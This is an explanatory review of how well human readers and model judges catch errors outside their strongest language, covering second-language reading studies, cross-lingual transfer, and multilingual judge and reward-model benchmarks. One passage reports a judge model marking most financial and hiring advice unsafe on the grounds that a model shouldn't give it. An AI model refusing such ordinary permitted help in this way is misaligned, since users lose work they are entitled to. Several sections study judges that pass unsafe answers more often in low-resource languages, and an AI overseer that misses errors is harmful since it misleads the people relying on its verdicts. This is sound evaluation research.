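Control over attention seems to matter as well as language skill. Hessel and Schroeder (2022) tracked the eye movements of 34 German teenagers as they read short English texts, some of which contained inconsistencies. According to Calvo Valiente and colleagues' summary, teenagers with good control over their attention checked their understanding more closely when the words were difficult, and those with poor control checked it less. Two reviewers who know Swahili equally well could therefore react to a hard passage in opposite ways.

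### The Moses illusion in a second language

If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark, people usually say two, although they know that it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It depends on the false name being close to the true one. *The how and the when of semantic illusions* (Fernandes, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) describes how people easily notice the mistake if the question is about George Washington. One explanation is that people only roughly match what they read against what they know, and Moses, another Old Testament figure, is a good enough match.

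Some psychologists hold that people think more deliberately in a foreign language, which should weaken the illusion by helping them notice Moses. Others point out that using a foreign language takes up attention, which should strengthen the illusion by leaving less attention for checking.

The evidence is against the first view and gives mixed support to the second. In Dhaene, Dirix and colleagues (2021), in *Moses or Noah?*, participants missed the anomaly in more than half of the trials overall, and missed it more often in their foreign language. They were native Dutch speakers with very good English. Fernandes and colleagues review several other studies:

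- In a master's thesis by Vaessen, Dutch speakers fell for more illusions in English than in Dutch when they heard the sentences, but not when they read them word by word. Their proficiency in English made no difference.
- Geipel and colleagues found similar rates in Italian and German among native Italian speakers.
- Bautista Martin found no difference between the languages of people who had grown up with both Spanish and Catalan.

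Fernandes and colleagues then tested people who spoke Portuguese and German, and the illusion occurred regardless of the language or the age at which they had learned German. None of these studies found that a second language helped.

For errors of this kind, the curve may be nearly flat. The anomaly is in one short sentence that most of these participants could understand perfectly well in either language, so the language made little difference to their comprehension. The studies provide less evidence about weak readers, because most participants were proficient.

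The task people are given may matter more than the language of the sentence. Dhaene and colleagues had participants answer questions, while Fernandes and colleagues had native speakers decide whether statements made sense, and left out statements about facts the participants did not know. The Portuguese speakers wrongly accepted anomalous statements only about 5 percentage points more often than they wrongly rejected sound ones, and the German speakers about 15 points more often. The studies also used different sentences, which could explain some of the difference in results, but the comparison suggests that a reviewer should be judging the text rather than using it to answer something else.

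### Knowing what one has missed

A reviewer with weak Swahili would be much safer to employ if she knew which of her judgments to distrust. Second-language readers are partly aware of what they don't understand. In Calvo Valiente and colleagues' study, all the students at A1 and A2 reported unknown words, and none at B2 or C1 did. But readers can notice that they don't know a word without noticing that two sentences they understand contradict each other. Most of the students who reported unknown words failed to report the contradiction, and some of those who missed it wrote that the text presented no obstacles to comprehension.

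Readers may also notice that something is odd and then blame themselves. Calvo Valiente and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who had detected a contradiction reinterpreted the passage, skipped it, or attributed their confusion to knowing little about the subject, instead of reporting the problem. A weak reader has more reason than a strong one to blame herself, since most of her confusion is her own fault. An overseer with this habit approves work by default, even after noticing the error.

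People who miss an error in a text may still have some sense that they have made a mistake. According to the usual account of the Moses illusion, people who fall for it have no such sense. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, 2025) reports three experiments that contradict this account. If a faint sense of error is common, asking overseers how sure they are could help catch some of the errors they would otherwise let through.

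In *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Javorský, Macháček and Bojar (2022) more directly compared what people reported while following a text with what they had understood. They showed 32 native Czech speakers German talks and videos with live, machine-translated Czech subtitles. The viewers estimated their own German at levels from none to C2. While watching, they pressed buttons to rate the subtitles from 3 (good) to 0 (did not understand at all). Afterwards they answered factual questions that a Czech teacher of German had written from the original German.

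Each question was about a particular moment in the recording, so the researchers could compare the rating at that moment with the later answer. The table shows whether ratings and answers were related at the 1% significance level.

| Viewers' German | Correct answers | Answers they did not know | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (8 people) | No | No | No |
| A1 or A2 (10 people) | Yes | Yes | No |
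| B1 or higher (14 people) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ratings of viewers who knew no German were not clearly related to what they learned. Beginners' ratings reflected whether they had missed something, but not whether they had misunderstood it. For an overseer, failing to notice a misunderstanding is worse than failing to notice a gap, because the overseer will pass on the misunderstanding as a confident verdict.

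But the groups were small, so each "No" in the table is weak evidence. The better German speakers also listened to the speech, so their correct answers did not always come from the subtitles they were rating.

A little German seems to have helped people judge the subtitles before it helped them understand the videos. In one part of the study, with 18 of the viewers and two videos, beginners answered 33% of the questions correctly when the subtitles appeared without delay, compared with 34% for viewers with no German and 58% for those at B1 or higher. Even if the beginners understood no more than viewers with no German, they may have known enough to hear when the subtitles did not match the speech.

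### Professional translators and other judges

Evaluating a translation differs from looking for contradictions because the judge has two texts to compare. If the translation is in her native language, she can read it perfectly but may still be unable to tell whether it is right, because she doesn't fully understand the original.

The same Czech group had run a pilot, reported in *Comprehension of Subtitles from Re-Translating Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Javorský, Macháček and Bojar, 2022), with 14 people who apparently also took part in the larger study. They concluded that viewers with no German, or only beginner's German (A1), had rated the subtitles for fluency, readability and flicker (the system kept rewriting them as more of the speech came in). These viewers could not rate the translation's accuracy because they could not follow the original. The four viewers with elementary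 to upper-intermediate German (A2 to B2) gave ratings that were related to their correct answers but not to their wrong ones.

Based on the larger study, Javorský and colleagues recommend that judges have at least B2, and preferably C1, in the source language, which would make the laborious questionnaires unnecessary. This is sensible, but the study did not establish the minimum level needed. Only two of the 32 viewers were at B1 and three at B2, and the results for the top group depend largely on eight people at C1.

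Expertise has also changed the answer to whether machines translate as well as people. In 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached parity with human translators on Chinese news translated into English. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had professional translators and non-experts compare the translations again. The professionals agreed with one another more often and distinguished more clearly between the systems. When Toral and colleagues counted only texts originally written in Chinese, they found that the machine had not reached parity.

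Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, varied how much text the judges saw. Professional translators preferred the human translation more strongly when they compared whole documents than when they compared single sentences. Some errors, such as translating the same name in two ways, show up only when sentences are read together. A judge who sees isolated sentences is in a similar position to the Spanish postgraduates, if they did read their English texts one sentence at a time.

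In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators, who could see the full document, mark each error in output from leading systems in the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one that crowd workers had produced for the competition, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals' judgements better than the crowd workers did.

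The professionals had more expertise but also used a different method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of comprehension. Translators are also trained to look for errors, which a fluent bilingual may never have done. Still, a different ranking is a more serious problem than a noisy one, because if crowd workers share a preference for translations that read smoothly, hiring more of them only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

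### Which errors weak readers can catch

People who understand little of a text are best at spotting faults visible within a few words. A Czech speaker who knows no German can tell when a Czech subtitle translated from German is clumsy, and a Spanish speaker with limited English can usually tell that "hot ice" is wrong. These judgements require only knowledge of the output language or a little general knowledge.

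Even so, some faults of grammar or style are hard to see in a language one is still learning. *Processing clause-internal discourse relations in a second language* (2022) examines German speakers reading French and argues that they may overlook a misused connective, such as a word that introduces a detail, if the sentence would work without any connective.

Errors of negation are probably among the hardest for these readers to catch. None of the experiments tested the removal of a "not" on its own, but the reversed main ideas come close, since each stated the opposite of what the text had explained. Even C1 readers missed more than half of these reversals in English. A sentence that has lost its "not" is still grammatical, on topic and made of familiar words. It may be close enough to what readers expect that they miss the error, as people do when a question puts Moses on the Ark instead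 of Noah.

These studies did not test wrong numbers and omissions separately, so the following points about them rest on reasoning alone. A reader notices a wrong number only if she knows the right figure or finds it elsewhere in the text. An omission leaves her nothing to check. If a translation leaves out the warning that a patient is allergic to penicillin, the remaining sentences can all be fluent and true, and only someone who understands the original well enough will notice that the warning is missing.

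## How a language model's comprehension varies across languages

Language models can often read a language that made up very little of their training text. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on a public collection of web text with 2.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in English and 770 million in Swahili, or 0.03% as many. A person who had read so little Swahili compared with English would struggle to read a medical text in Swahili, but the leading models of late 2026 answer exam questions in Swahili nearly as well as in English. They do this through cross-lingual transfer, using in one language what they learned mostly from others.

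### How transfer works

A model learns all its languages by predicting the next token, and it uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for all of them. Swahili and English texts describe the same world, so the Swahili word *dozi* appears near words for patients, injections and numbers, as *dose* does in English. A model that represents the two words similarly can use what it learned about one to predict text containing the other.

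*When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises the usual account of how such a model answers a question. The first layers, or steps of computation, turn the words into concepts that several languages share. The middle layers work on these concepts, and the last layers turn the result into words of the output language. A model therefore needs only enough Swahili to get from the words to the concepts, and can then use what it learned about penicillin in English.

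Several findings support this account. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model's representations of sentences with the same meaning in English and another language are most alike in its middle layers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found internal features shared across English, French and Chinese. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that shared representations also formed in models trained without a dominant language, so English need not be the intermediary.

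*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tests whether models use similar representations or only form them as a by-product, by changing the internal states and observing the effect on grammar. In 15 languages and four models, the same mechanisms served the same grammatical functions in different languages. But according to *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), how far a model shares concepts between distant languages such as English and Mandarin depends heavily on its training.

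### Two tests on parallel material

*The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known reading test for many languages. It has 900 multiple-choice questions on 488 short passages, which human translators put into 122 language variants (115 languages, some of them in two scripts). According to one passage, most insects can fold back their wings, which lets them hide in more places. The reader must pick what this ability increases, and the wrong options include food supply and finding mates, which the passage links to flying. Answering requires no outside knowledge. A simple program that looked only at which words occurred scored 28%. Four of the researchers averaged 97.6% on about 30 English questions each, but nobody measured how well people do in the other languages. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) later reused the passages to check whether model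 judges score the same content alike in every language.

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. With 900 questions, luck alone will usually put a guesser between 22% and 28%. If a model understands a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

and so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 50% then corresponds to understanding a third of the questions.

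A model that scores near 25% on a multiple-choice test may understand some of the language but fail at the format. In *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B*, Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and colleagues (2026) gave the Tajik questions to the smallest of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It answered "A" to 95% of them. After training on Tajik, its score rose from 23.1% to 27.3%, but its preferences among the letters also changed, so the researchers did not count the rise as better understanding. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by having the model write out the answer instead of choosing a letter.

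*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) extends the MMLU test to 42 languages. MMLU is a set of English exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Professionals translated the questions into 14 of the languages, volunteers and other community members into 11, and machine translation was used for 16. Annotators checked a sample of 2,850 questions and found that 28% required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, most of it Western. The questions come with no passage to read, so the model must both understand the question and know the facts, as an overseer must. A low score could therefore reflect a failure at either.

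Testing one model on the same questions in different languages helps separate its comprehension of a language from its reasoning ability. In 2023, Bandarkar and colleagues tested Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, in 91 languages other than English. It averaged 44.1% on questions in those languages and 57.1% when software first translated everything into English. The questions and the model's reasoning ability were the same, so the 13-point difference must come from the language. The true loss was probably larger, because the translation software made mistakes and the model scored 78.8% on the English originals.

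### What makes transfer weaker

The most obvious obstacle to a model's understanding of a language is a lack of text, since a model can learn to connect Swahili words to concepts only by seeing Swahili. However, *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (2025) reports that a model's performance in a language does not always follow the amount of text it saw in that language.

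Poor tokenization makes the little text available in some languages less useful. A tokenizer cuts text into units from a fixed list before a model reads it, and most of the list usually serves the languages with the most text. A common English word is a single unit, while a Swahili word may be split into several fragments that mean little by themselves. In *Rethinking BPE* (2026), removing much of a tokenizer's list significantly lowered scores on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, in well-covered languages but hardly changed them in Sinhala and Swahili, which had few useful units to lose. Those two languages also started with low scores, which had less room to fall.

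A shared script and a shared language family both help a model transfer what it learns from one language to another. Longpre and colleagues trained models on two languages in equal parts and measured how much text they needed to match a model trained on only one. A score of 0 means the second language neither helped nor hindered. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so adding a second language usually slowed learning of the first, at least in models of this size (2 billion parameters). English helped most often, ranking among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages.

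A language's script seems to matter much more when a model recalls facts than when it reasons. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, scored how much of a model's accuracy carries over from the source language, usually English, to others. On questions about facts found in only one language's Wikipedia, the score was 79 for languages with the same script as the source and 62 for the rest. On mathematics problems, it was about 89 for both groups. A model may have trouble connecting a name it learned in Latin letters with its spelling in Arabic or Bengali, whereas the steps of a calculation do not depend on spelling. A model judge that has to recall a drug's properties may therefore lose more accuracy in an unfamiliar script than one that only has to check arithmetic.

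### How performance grows with text

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, from its size and the amount of text it trained on. Longpre and colleagues fitted theirs to 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the effective amount of text. *E* is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, and the other letters are constants fitted for each language. In *D*, text in the target language counts in full, and text in other languages counts at a fitted rate to account for transfer. Repeated text counts for less with each pass.

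For models trained only on Swahili, the last term is e^5.51/*D*^0.26. With the 770 million tokens available, it is 1.21. Ten times as much new text would reduce it to 0.66, and a hundred times as much to 0.37, so the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by nearly twice as much as the second. Extrapolating much further would be unreliable, because the fitted *E* for Swahili is zero, which wrongly implies that a model could eventually predict real Swahili perfectly.

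A second formula from the same study covers models that serve several languages. Adding languages takes up capacity, but each language needs less text because text in the others helps too. To serve four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is about 32% less text per language. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which predicts loss from the total transfer a language receives, also finds smooth curves.

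Accuracy on a reading test, however, can behave differently from loss, which measures prediction. In Bandarkar and colleagues' 2023 results for the first Llama models, English comprehension improved rapidly with model size, while the average for the other languages was still barely above chance.

| Parameters | Belebele, English | Belebele, average of other variants |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 37.3% | 27.6% |
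| 13 billion | 53.3% | 30.2% |
| 30 billion | 73.1% | 35.9% |
| 65 billion | 82.5% | 40.5% |

The average in the last column rises gradually, but results vary widely between variants. At 65 billion parameters, the model reached 70% in about an eighth of the variants and stayed below 50% in three quarters of them. Only the two largest versions did clearly better than guessing in Japanese and Greek, which the developers had not listed among the model's training languages.

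The Tajik study comes closest to measuring how comprehension of a single language changes with the amount of training text. Saidzoda and colleagues further trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in several ways.

| Further training in Tajik | Text loss | Belebele, Tajik |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 57.9% |
| Light training (amount of text not recorded) | 2.13 | 58.0% |
| Raw text from books | 1.83 | 65.3% |
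| Raw text from books, news and Wikipedia | 1.58 | 67.8% |
| The same, then 1.2 million chat examples | 1.63 | 69.3% |

Comprehension did not change at first, then rose by seven points and levelled off. This might indicate a threshold, but the light training also changed fewer of the model's parameters, so the amount of text may not explain the difference. In the fourth row, the model was trained four times on about 375 million tokens of raw text. A similar programme had no measurable effect on comprehension in a version with 0.6 billion parameters, which finished at 30.9%. A model may need considerable knowledge already before more text in a new language improves its comprehension, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis because the two programmes were not identical.

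Examples of tasks in the target language seem to help less than raw text. The 1.2 million chat examples raised the score by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Bandarkar and colleagues had earlier trained three small models on reading questions, first in English alone and then in machine translations into all the target languages. The translated examples raised the average score in languages other than English by 4 to 5 points.

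Whether such curves seem to bend also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. The quality of the result correlated strongly (*r* = 0.86) with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line fits fairly well, so each tenfold increase in text brings a similar gain. On an ordinary axis, English is at 41% and German, the next language, is at 6%, so every language except English falls in the left-hand seventh of the graph, where quality appears to rise steeply and then flatten. Someone who saw only this graph might report a threshold at a tiny share of web text. The logarithmic axis suits comparisons between languages whose shares differ by factors of thousands, but a developer who pays for each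 extra token has good reason to look at the ordinary one.

### The gap to English in late 2026

Bajpai and colleagues compared 20 models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that accuracy in other languages rises almost linearly with accuracy in English (or whichever language is the source). A model that improves in English therefore usually improves elsewhere too, even if it transfers no better than before. This means the raw gap in accuracy between languages can mislead. On a test of exam questions, the gap was 2.7 points for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and 6.4 for one with 27 billion, because the smaller model had little accuracy to lose. The larger model transferred better, keeping 77% of its accuracy across languages compared with 58% for the smaller one.

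By that measure, transfer has improved substantially. The median, where 1 means no loss, rose from 0.75 among older models to 0.93 among newer ones on the exam questions, and from 0.90 to 0.97 on mathematics. Recall of facts did not improve similarly. The researchers warn that newer models may have seen some of the test questions in training.

*Multilingual support*, in Anthropic's current documentation, gives each model's Global-MMLU scores as a percentage of its English score. These are four of the 14 languages.

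| Model | German | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.4% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The gap has almost closed for the strongest model, even in Yoruba. In October 2025, an older version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed Yoruba scores for Anthropic's models that were 46% to 79% of their English scores. That version used a different translation of MMLU, so its scores are only roughly comparable with the current ones, but the new translation is unlikely to explain most of so large a change.

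The remaining gap is mainly a problem for smaller models, which an organisation might choose as cheap judges. Anthropic also ran every model at its highest reasoning effort, which may not be practical for a judge that has to process thousands of items.

Other tests show larger gaps. In *DeepSEA* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored about the same on scientific reasoning in English (86.5) and low-resource languages (86.1), but its score on questions about a passage dropped from 87.9 to 81.7. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse in the low-resource languages. The gap also grows when a task takes many steps. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested models as agents in English and ten other languages. Claude Opus 4.7, which is older than the models in the table, solved 82.7% of the English tasks at least once in three attempts,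 compared with 73.6% in the other languages. When it had to succeed on all three attempts, the gap widened from 9 points to 17.5. Faults in the translated tasks probably account for some of this. Still, a model that understands an item on one attempt but not the next would be an erratic overseer, and asking each question only once would not reveal the problem.

### Reading and writing

A model can understand a language it writes badly, or write it fluently with little understanding. Before any further training, the Tajik model with 8 billion parameters predicted Tajik text rather poorly, with a loss of 2.74, but answered 57.9% of the reading questions correctly. The model with 0.6 billion parameters finished training with a much better loss of 1.95 but scored barely above chance on the questions. It wrote in fluent Tajik that Dushanbe was the capital of Japan. In 2025, Saidzoda and colleagues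 had judged all their models by reading their output, and every model had seemed to be an improvement.

This fits the three-stage account of transfer. To read Tajik, a model must map Tajik words to concepts. To write it, the model must also choose the right endings and word order. A large model can write Tajik poorly and still understand the gist of a Tajik text. In a small model, the last layers may have learned which Tajik words tend to follow one another without much connection to anything the model knows.

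Language models' knowledge of grammar also varies across languages. On the grammar test in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), where guessing scores 50%, the largest open models got 60% to 69% in languages with little or no training text. The best of them reached almost 99% in the languages with the most training text.

Language models that translate well can still be poor at judging grammar. Burkert and colleagues asked more than 50 models whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. Linguists had written the sentences to test rules that English lacks, such as Finnish vowel harmony, and kept the ones that were hardest for models, so low scores were to be expected. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were more likely to accept an ungrammatical sentence than to reject a grammatical one,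 much as the human moderator in Kenya left up videos he could not understand.

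## What happens to model judges' scores outside English

In 2024, Son and colleagues used the Belebele reading test to compare how model judges and reward models score the same content in 122 language variants. Each prompt asked for an example of a reading comprehension test in a given language. The good answer was a real Belebele item, and the bad answer combined an unrelated passage, question and options from different items. Anyone who understood the language could easily tell the two apart. Each language had 50 items, with the same mismatches across languages.

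In languages with less training text, good answers scored lower and bad answers scored higher, so both moved towards the middle of the scale. This happened with GPT-4, Prometheus 2 (an open model trained as a judge) and a Skywork reward model. All three are old by now, so the result is a better guide to how weak comprehension affects scores than to how a current judge would score a text in Swahili.

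Son and colleagues summarise the effect for each judge in a Language Consistency Index:

LCI = (1/*N*) × Σ (Δ*ᵢ* / Δ_max)

Here *N* is the number of languages, Δ*ᵢ* is the average score of the good answers in language *i* minus the average score of the bad ones, and Δ_max is the largest such gap. If a judge's gap is 4 points in English, 2 in Swahili and 1 in Amharic, the index is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. OpenAI's models scored close to 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models generally scored no higher than 0.6.

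The index measures how consistent a judge is across languages, so a bad judge can still score well on it. A judge that gave every good answer 3.1 and every bad answer 3.0 would get a perfect index of 1. The index also can't show how performance declines, because a judge that gets steadily worse as training text becomes scarcer can get the same figure as one that does well in half the languages and badly in the rest. That pattern is visible only in the scores for each language, where the gap between good and bad answers tended to be narrower in languages with less training text.

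### Invented flaws and invented merits

Son and colleagues read the feedback from Prometheus 2 and found that it sometimes gave the same answer opposite scores in different languages, so an average near the middle doesn't necessarily mean that the judge gives a 3 when it is unsure. It gave one good answer 5 out of 5 in English, calling its question "clear, focused, and directly related to the content", but 1 out of 5 in Malayalam, because the question was supposedly "disconnected from the passage". It gave a bad answer 1 in English, because the passage and the question were unrelated, but 5 in Amharic, praising a passage that "supports the clear question".

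So at least some of the averages near the middle come from mixing right and wrong extreme scores. Suppose a judge understands a share *k* of the items and scores them correctly, as 5 or 1. It scores the rest 5 or 1 at random, which averages 3. The average is then 3 + 2*k* for good answers and 3 − 2*k* for bad ones, so the gap between them is 4*k*.

| Share understood | Good answers | Bad answers | Gap |
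|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

In this model, the gap narrows in proportion to the loss of comprehension, so the scores lose information gradually and carry some until the gap reaches zero. If we count a 5 as approval, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate equals *k*, which is the straight line from the first section. But Son and colleagues plotted scores against the amount of training text and did not measure how many items each judge understood. If comprehension dropped suddenly once the training text fell below some amount, the gap would drop suddenly too.

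A narrow gap harms single verdicts more than it harms averages. At *k* = 0.25, the judge would score the good answer higher in 39% of pairs, lower in 14%, and the same in 47%. Averaged over thousands of answers, its scores could still show which of two systems was better, but relying on it to approve a particular medical answer would be a large risk.

A narrower range of scores also makes it hard to compare improvements across languages. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) trained models to teach ten African languages and had GPT-5.2 grade them. They chose this judge because GPT models lead a table of results on tasks in African languages, but those results show how well the models perform tasks, not how well they grade. If GPT-5.2's scores fall in a narrower range in Tigrinya than in Swahili, the same real improvement would look smaller in Tigrinya.

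### Why judging mathematics got easier

In other parts of the benchmark, 12 judges and reward models had to give the better of two answers a higher score, in up to 11 languages per part. They did so 68.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was lower in low-resource languages than in English, by 12.8% on questions about rhymes, spelling and similar features of language, and by 18.4% on safety. Most were already near or below 50% on safety, so the drop means they preferred the unsafe answer even more often in low-resource languages.

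On mathematics, however, judges were more accurate in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues attribute this to how they made the wrong solutions. They had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, solve each problem 32 times in the language of the question, then picked one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The model's wrong solutions were convincing in high-resource languages, but its reasoning in low-resource languages was often plainly bad, so a judge could reject it with less understanding.

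A judge's detection rate can therefore rise while its comprehension falls, if the system it judges gets worse even faster. This may help an organisation whose judge and chatbot are both weak in Hausa. But to measure comprehension, a study has to keep the faults equally hard to spot in every language, for instance by translating the same wrong solution.

### Five judges in 25 languages

Fu and Liu measured how consistently models judge the same answer in different languages. They tested five models on question answering, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue, in 25 languages altogether. For each model, they treated the verdicts in each language as a separate rater's and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They report an average of about 0.3 and conclude that language models are not yet reliable judges of multilingual output. The values they print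 are lower, averaging 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

When nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be as low as 0.3 even if the judge rarely changes its verdict between languages. That may apply here, because every answer in the study was a correct reference answer, and a good judge would approve nearly all of them.

Suppose a judge approves 95% of the answers in English and 95% in Swahili, and its rejections in one language are independent of its rejections in the other. It approves 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the answers in both languages and rejects 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% in both, so the verdicts agree 90.5% of the time. Chance would produce the same agreement, so kappa is (0.905 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.

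If we add an equal number of wrong answers and the judge rejects 95% of them in each language, again with unrelated mistakes, its verdicts still agree 90.5% of the time. But it now approves half of all the answers, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa rises from 0 to (0.905 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.81, although the judge is no more accurate than before.

When all the answers are correct, kappa measures whether the judge makes the same mistakes in every language. To reach a kappa of 1, the judge would have to reject some correct answers, and the same ones in every language. Kappa is undefined for a perfect judge, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

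Since Fu and Liu also report how many answers each model approved, we can calculate how often the verdicts in two languages agreed. If a judge approves a share *p* of answers, the agreement expected by chance is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

| Judge and task | Answers approved | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |
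| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 have almost the same kappa for opposite reasons. GPT-3.5 correctly approved nearly everything, and its few mistakes were on different answers in different languages. Llama 3.3 rejected nearly half of the correct translations, and its verdict on an answer in one language did little to predict its verdict on the same answer in another. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, but its verdicts agreed across languages less often than GPT-3.5's.

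Lopsided verdicts therefore explain only some of Fu and Liu's low figures. On mathematics, the judges approved just 56% to 85% of the correct solutions and wrongly rejected the rest. Fu and Liu also found that agreement with the English verdicts tended to be higher for Spanish and German than for languages such as Arabic and Telugu. This fits the idea that agreement declines in languages with less available text, though the differences in kappa may again partly reflect how many answers the judge approved in each language. The same problem affects their finding that neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved consistency.

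### When agreement of 99% means little

Lopsided verdicts are common in safety work because most outputs are acceptable. For *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer English requests, and used Google Translate to translate the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six model judges then decided, among other things, whether each answer was safe. The researchers report both raw agreement across the six languages and Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. These are the results for requests in areas such as financial advice and hiring decisions.

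| Judge | Raw agreement across languages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100.0% | undefined |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 |
| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the least consistent judge by raw agreement but the most consistent by alpha. It judged most of the English answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, and it tended to object to the same answers in each language. GPT-4o mini gave every answer the same verdict, so its perfect agreement isn't evidence of good judgment.

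Vishnubhotla and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both raw agreement and alpha. Raw agreement shows how often translation changes the verdict. Alpha shows whether the judge gives its less common verdict, usually a warning, to the same answers in each language. Neither can show which verdicts were correct, because no person had labelled the answers.

For the other set of answers, to requests involving violence, crime and similar subjects, the six judges' raw agreement about safety was 92% in English and 90% in Telugu. Alpha fell from 0.60 in English to 0.56 in Farsi, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. About half of the fall from English to Telugu comes from the verdicts being more lopsided in Telugu. If they had been as mixed as in English, the Telugu alpha would have been about 0.52. With only 56 answers per language, the rest of the difference could be due to chance.

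### Reward models and the two ways a scale can fail

Reward models are usually tested differently, on whether they give the better of two answers to the same prompt a higher score. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) machine-translated an English benchmark of this kind into 23 languages, had people check the translations, and removed faulty items. They tested 25 models, including general language models acting as judges. The general models did about 3% worse on average than in English, while models trained specifically to score or rank answers did more than 8% worse.

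The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, varied little, from 81.9% in Farsi to 85.2% in French. Tülu 2, a much smaller model, ranged from 57.5% in Farsi to 73.6% in German. The ten best models scored about two points lower than in English on reasoning questions, and about six points lower on chat and safety. In Son and colleagues' test, wrong solutions became easier to spot in lower-resource languages. That did not happen here because the wrong solutions were translations of the same English ones.

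Accuracy was generally higher in languages with more data. However, the benchmark includes no very low-resource languages such as Yoruba or Amharic, so it would miss a threshold that appears only in languages with less data than those it tests. Some of the loss in accuracy comes from the translations, since scores rose by 1 to 3 points when Gureja and colleagues used a better translation system.

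A judge can choose the better of two answers even if its scores are inconsistent. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used the same items but looked at the scores themselves, from four model judges and four reward models. The scores were higher in languages with less text on the web. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom, about half a point apart on the judges' 1-to-5 scale. Among the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81. Faulty translations are an unlikely cause, because they should have lowered the scores.

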